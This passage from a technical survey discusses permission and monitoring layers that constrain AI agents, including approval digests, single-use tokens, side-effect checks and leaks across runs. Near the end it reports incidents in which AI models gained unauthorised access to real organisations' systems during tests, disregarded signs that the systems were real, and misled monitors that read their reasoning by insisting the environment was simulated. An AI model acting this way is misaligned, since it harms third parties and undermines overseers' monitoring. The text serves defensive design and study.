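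If the layer only counted approvals, an agent could obtain approval for a harmless patch and use it to commit a different one. Gu and Zhu prevent this by storing a digest with each approval, a short code computed from the patch's content. The layer permits a commit only if the patch's digest matches the stored one, so the inequality holds for each patch separately.

Single-use tokens can still fail to prevent a repeated action when a reply gets lost. Suppose a user confirms a $500 transfer, and the software issues a token that authorizes one payment. The transfer succeeds, but the agent never receives the reply and asks again. The software issues a second token for the same confirmation, and the money is sent twice.

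Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, simulated such failures in 10,152 runs with three model families. The agents repeated their request in 39.8% of runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an unclear result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. These figures measure how often agents repeat a request after a failure, not how often failures occur.

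Their system, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of each confirmation, the action it covers and the number of permitted uses b. A repeated request leads back to the existing record instead of creating a new permission. The system aims to guarantee that

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issued uses ≤ b,

where admissions are the uses that the layer has allowed to start and effects are what happens outside the layer. CapLease records that a use has started before it calls the tool. After a crash, it resumes that use under the same identifying key instead of starting a new one. The limit on effects also depends on the tool, which has to recognise the key and return the earlier result instead of acting again. With a tool that did not do this, Xu and colleagues still observed duplicate effects.

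The layer must also recognise when two differently written calls request the same action. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%.

Permissions that an agent can use up are also harder to revise. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which one permission covers a single deletion of file B and the next covers a single deletion of file A. The layer counts each deletion against the first unused permission that covers it. If the company widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the remaining one lets the agent delete A again but not B. The change therefore blocks a legitimate sequence of calls and allows a harmful one.

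The software checks whether a revision preserves every sequence of calls that the old rules allowed. Of 51 test revisions, it certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that did not. Certification does not show that a revision is safe, since raising a limit from one email to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second email.

Prescribing a fixed sequence of actions makes it easier to rule out repeated use, because a reviewer can see that "commit" appears only once. But if the reply to the commit gets lost, the layer still has to decide whether to repeat the step. A prescribed sequence therefore needs the same permanent record and support from the tool.

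### Permitted calls with harmful content or side effects

Gu and Zhu's guarantee covers which actions occur, in which order and how often, but not whether a patch contains a backdoor or whether an attacker chose an email's recipient. They leave such questions to tests, human review and a separate check of each action's arguments, but they do not analyse that check. If a reviewer approves a malicious patch by mistake, the digest ensures only that the agent publishes that exact patch.

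Rules about where data comes from can narrow this gap. In Shivakumar and colleagues' main example, an agent is allowed to send the public parts of a private report to Alice. The layer requires the text to come from a program that removes the private fields, and the address to come from the company's directory. An attacker who tells the agent to send the full report or use another address therefore fails.

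The first version of the rule allowed the agent to run the program on an attacker's text instead of the report and send the result. A further rule about the program's input fixed this, but somebody had to notice the problem first. The layer would also accept a wrong address if an attacker had changed the directory.

Even a call with the right arguments can have a result that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes an invoice's status from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, a small program that runs automatically after certain changes, also creates a notification. The call reports success, although the company approved only the status change.

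Their system, EffectMatch, compares the list of approved changes A with the list of observed changes E. The result is

- exact if the system has observed every change and E = A,
- diverged if it has observed every change and E ≠ A, and
- indeterminate if it cannot establish that it has observed every change.

With a suitable database, EffectMatch makes the changes provisionally and saves them only if the result is exact. It also ties each approval to the state in which somebody gave it. If the company approves a payment to a supplier and then blocks that supplier, the approval lapses.

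In a comparison with EffectMatch, an AgentSpec rule that checks database commands before they run rejected all nine commands that openly contained an unapproved change. In another 27 runs, the commands were acceptable, but triggers added, omitted or altered data. The rule had no basis for rejecting these commands, while EffectMatch rejected all 27 results. On 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results and saved all 36 correct ones. A simpler safeguard that discarded changes only after a tool reported an error saved all 117 incorrect results.

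This method requires someone other than the agent to specify the approved result in advance. That is practical for an invoice, but much harder for a task such as reorganising a project's files. The system must also be able to observe every place where a change could occur. If the effect is on another company's server, EffectMatch may detect it only afterwards, when it can stop the agent from continuing but cannot reverse a payment.

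If a prescription fixes the arguments as well as the tool, the agent cannot choose a harmful recipient. The prescription does not help if the agent wrote the patch that the prescribed action publishes. It also does not stop the trigger, which would run no matter who chose the call. But a company can rehearse a fixed sequence on a copy of its database, where it could discover the trigger's notification before approving the sequence.

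### Requirements that compare two runs

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday and busy on Wednesday. The assistant proposes Tuesday if Wednesday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if it is a confidential job interview. Both proposals are accurate and neither mentions the interview, but a colleague who knows this pattern can infer the interview when the assistant proposes Thursday.

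This leak is a difference between two runs that should have had the same result, so nobody can find it by examining one run. Proposing Thursday would be harmless if the assistant did so regardless of the reason for Wednesday's appointment.

Safety properties, to which Schneider's theorem confines monitors that can only halt a run, and liveness properties both define a set of acceptable runs. A system meets such a requirement if each of its runs is in the set. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced a more general kind of requirement that applies to all the system's runs together. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system has the property if the set of all its possible runs is one of them. For the scheduling assistant, the requirement is that for any two runs r and r′,

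if request(r) = request(r′) and free(r) = free(r′), then proposal(r) = proposal(r′).

Computer scientists studied such requirements long before they had this name. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, traces one of them, noninterference, to 1982. It requires that one user observe the same things whether or not another user, who handles secrets, acts. The limits on total risk discussed earlier also concern several runs together.

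Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot detect any violation of a requirement like the assistant's if it judges each run separately and never rejects an acceptable run. Permission for every action therefore does not guarantee that the agent's behaviour as a whole is permitted.

One remedy is for a company to give the assistant the same request and free days several times, changing only the reason for Wednesday's appointment. If the assistant chooses partly at random, however, comparing the runs gives only statistical evidence. Suppose it proposes Tuesday in 60% of runs when the appointment is an ordinary meeting and in 50% when it is an interview. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 390 runs with each reason to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

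For a finite model, a program can make the comparison in advance. It follows two copies of the model side by side and searches for runs with the same request and free days but different proposals. Finkbeiner notes that checking a requirement on all pairs of runs takes little memory relative to the size of the model. Requirements that mix "for all runs" with "there is a run" are harder to check, and each further switch between the two can exponentially increase the computation needed. This approach could verify a simple scheduling program, but nobody has a finite model that describes how a language model chooses.

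A company can also accept false alarms. For example, the layer could block every proposal after the assistant has read the reasons for the appointments. This would prevent the leak, but it would also stop assistants that would not have leaked anything.

Alternatively, a separate component can write the proposal from the list of free days alone. The proposal then cannot depend on the reasons, because the component never receives them. This requires an extra execution and can make the assistant less useful. For example, the component cannot offer Wednesday even if the appointment that day would be easy to move.

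Prescribing the agent's exact action can close this gap where a permitted set does not. If the layer permits both Tuesday and Thursday, the set itself reveals nothing, but the agent's choice between them may depend on the interview. If the layer instead prescribes the exact message and computes it only from the request and the free days, the message is the same for an interview as for an ordinary meeting. This works only if the agent has no other way to send a signal. The agent could, for example, send the message early for an ordinary meeting and late for an interview. A layer that can only block actions cannot prevent this, so it would also have to control the timing.

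### When the model does not match the world

Gu and Zhu state four assumptions under which a safety proof about the model also applies to the real system. Let x be the actual state of the system and s the state in the layer's record, and write x ~ s if s correctly describes x. The initial states are x₀ and s₀.

| Assumption | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial correspondence | x₀ ~ s₀ | The record starts with an approval that nobody gave. |
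| Step simulation | If x ~ s before a step, the updated record correctly describes the new state after it. | The layer mistakes a call that deletes the live database for one that deletes a test database. |
| Safety reflection | If x ~ s and the model does not forbid s, then x is safe. | The modeller forgot to forbid states in which a password has leaked. |
| Complete mediation | Every consequential action by the agent passes through the layer, and the layer registers every relevant outside event. | The agent calls the deployment service directly, or nobody reports an incident to the layer. |

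The proof goes step by step. Initial correspondence means the record is correct at the start. Complete mediation means every later step is a permitted action, a registered event or an internal step, such as drafting text, which leaves the record unchanged. Step simulation keeps the record correct in all three cases. A safe rule never lets the record reach a forbidden state, so the actual state is always safe by safety reflection. Every assumption is needed, because a system that violates only one can become unsafe in the way the table describes.

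Some of these assumptions are easier to secure than others. A company can isolate the agent and keep passwords in a separate program so that the agent cannot act without the layer, but this does not ensure that the layer registers outside events. Tool results and approvals can pass through the layer automatically. For incidents, another system has to report them to the layer, or the layer has to check that system before each release. There must also be no incident between the check and the release. The layer can stop and call a person if it receives an event that the model rules out, but it cannot react to an event that it never receives.

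Security tests of Anthropic's models illustrate how a false assumption can go unnoticed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four occurred in test environments built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems belonged to the exercise.

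Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, neither of which knew that the connection was open. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found them only when it reviewed old tests in July and August. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that had internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

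These tests did not use Gu and Zhu's method, but its assumptions help to locate the error. Initial correspondence failed because the description of the environment was wrong from the start. Complete mediation failed because the models could act on outside systems through an unsupervised connection. A tester can reasonably permit almost any action in a closed environment because no outsider can be harmed. The open connection removed that justification for such a wide permitted set.

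The mismatch does not fully explain the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real, although it still believed that the intended isolation would have prevented the incidents. A mismatch also does not explain a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

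A second check may fail for the same reason as the first if it relies on the same false information. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed one of the incidents, because the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated misled them. Other new monitors, which can block actions during a run, detected the behaviour reliably.

Prescribing the actions would have made the tests easier to check. A reviewer can read through a fixed sequence and list every system it contacts, whereas an agent with a wide permitted set may find routes that nobody considered. But a reviewer who is wrong about the environment will carry that mistake into the review. In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. A reviewer who believed the network was closed could have approved a command to connect to that name, and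 the command could have reached the real site. To catch this error, somebody would have had to test the environment itself, for example by trying to open an outside connection before the exercise began.
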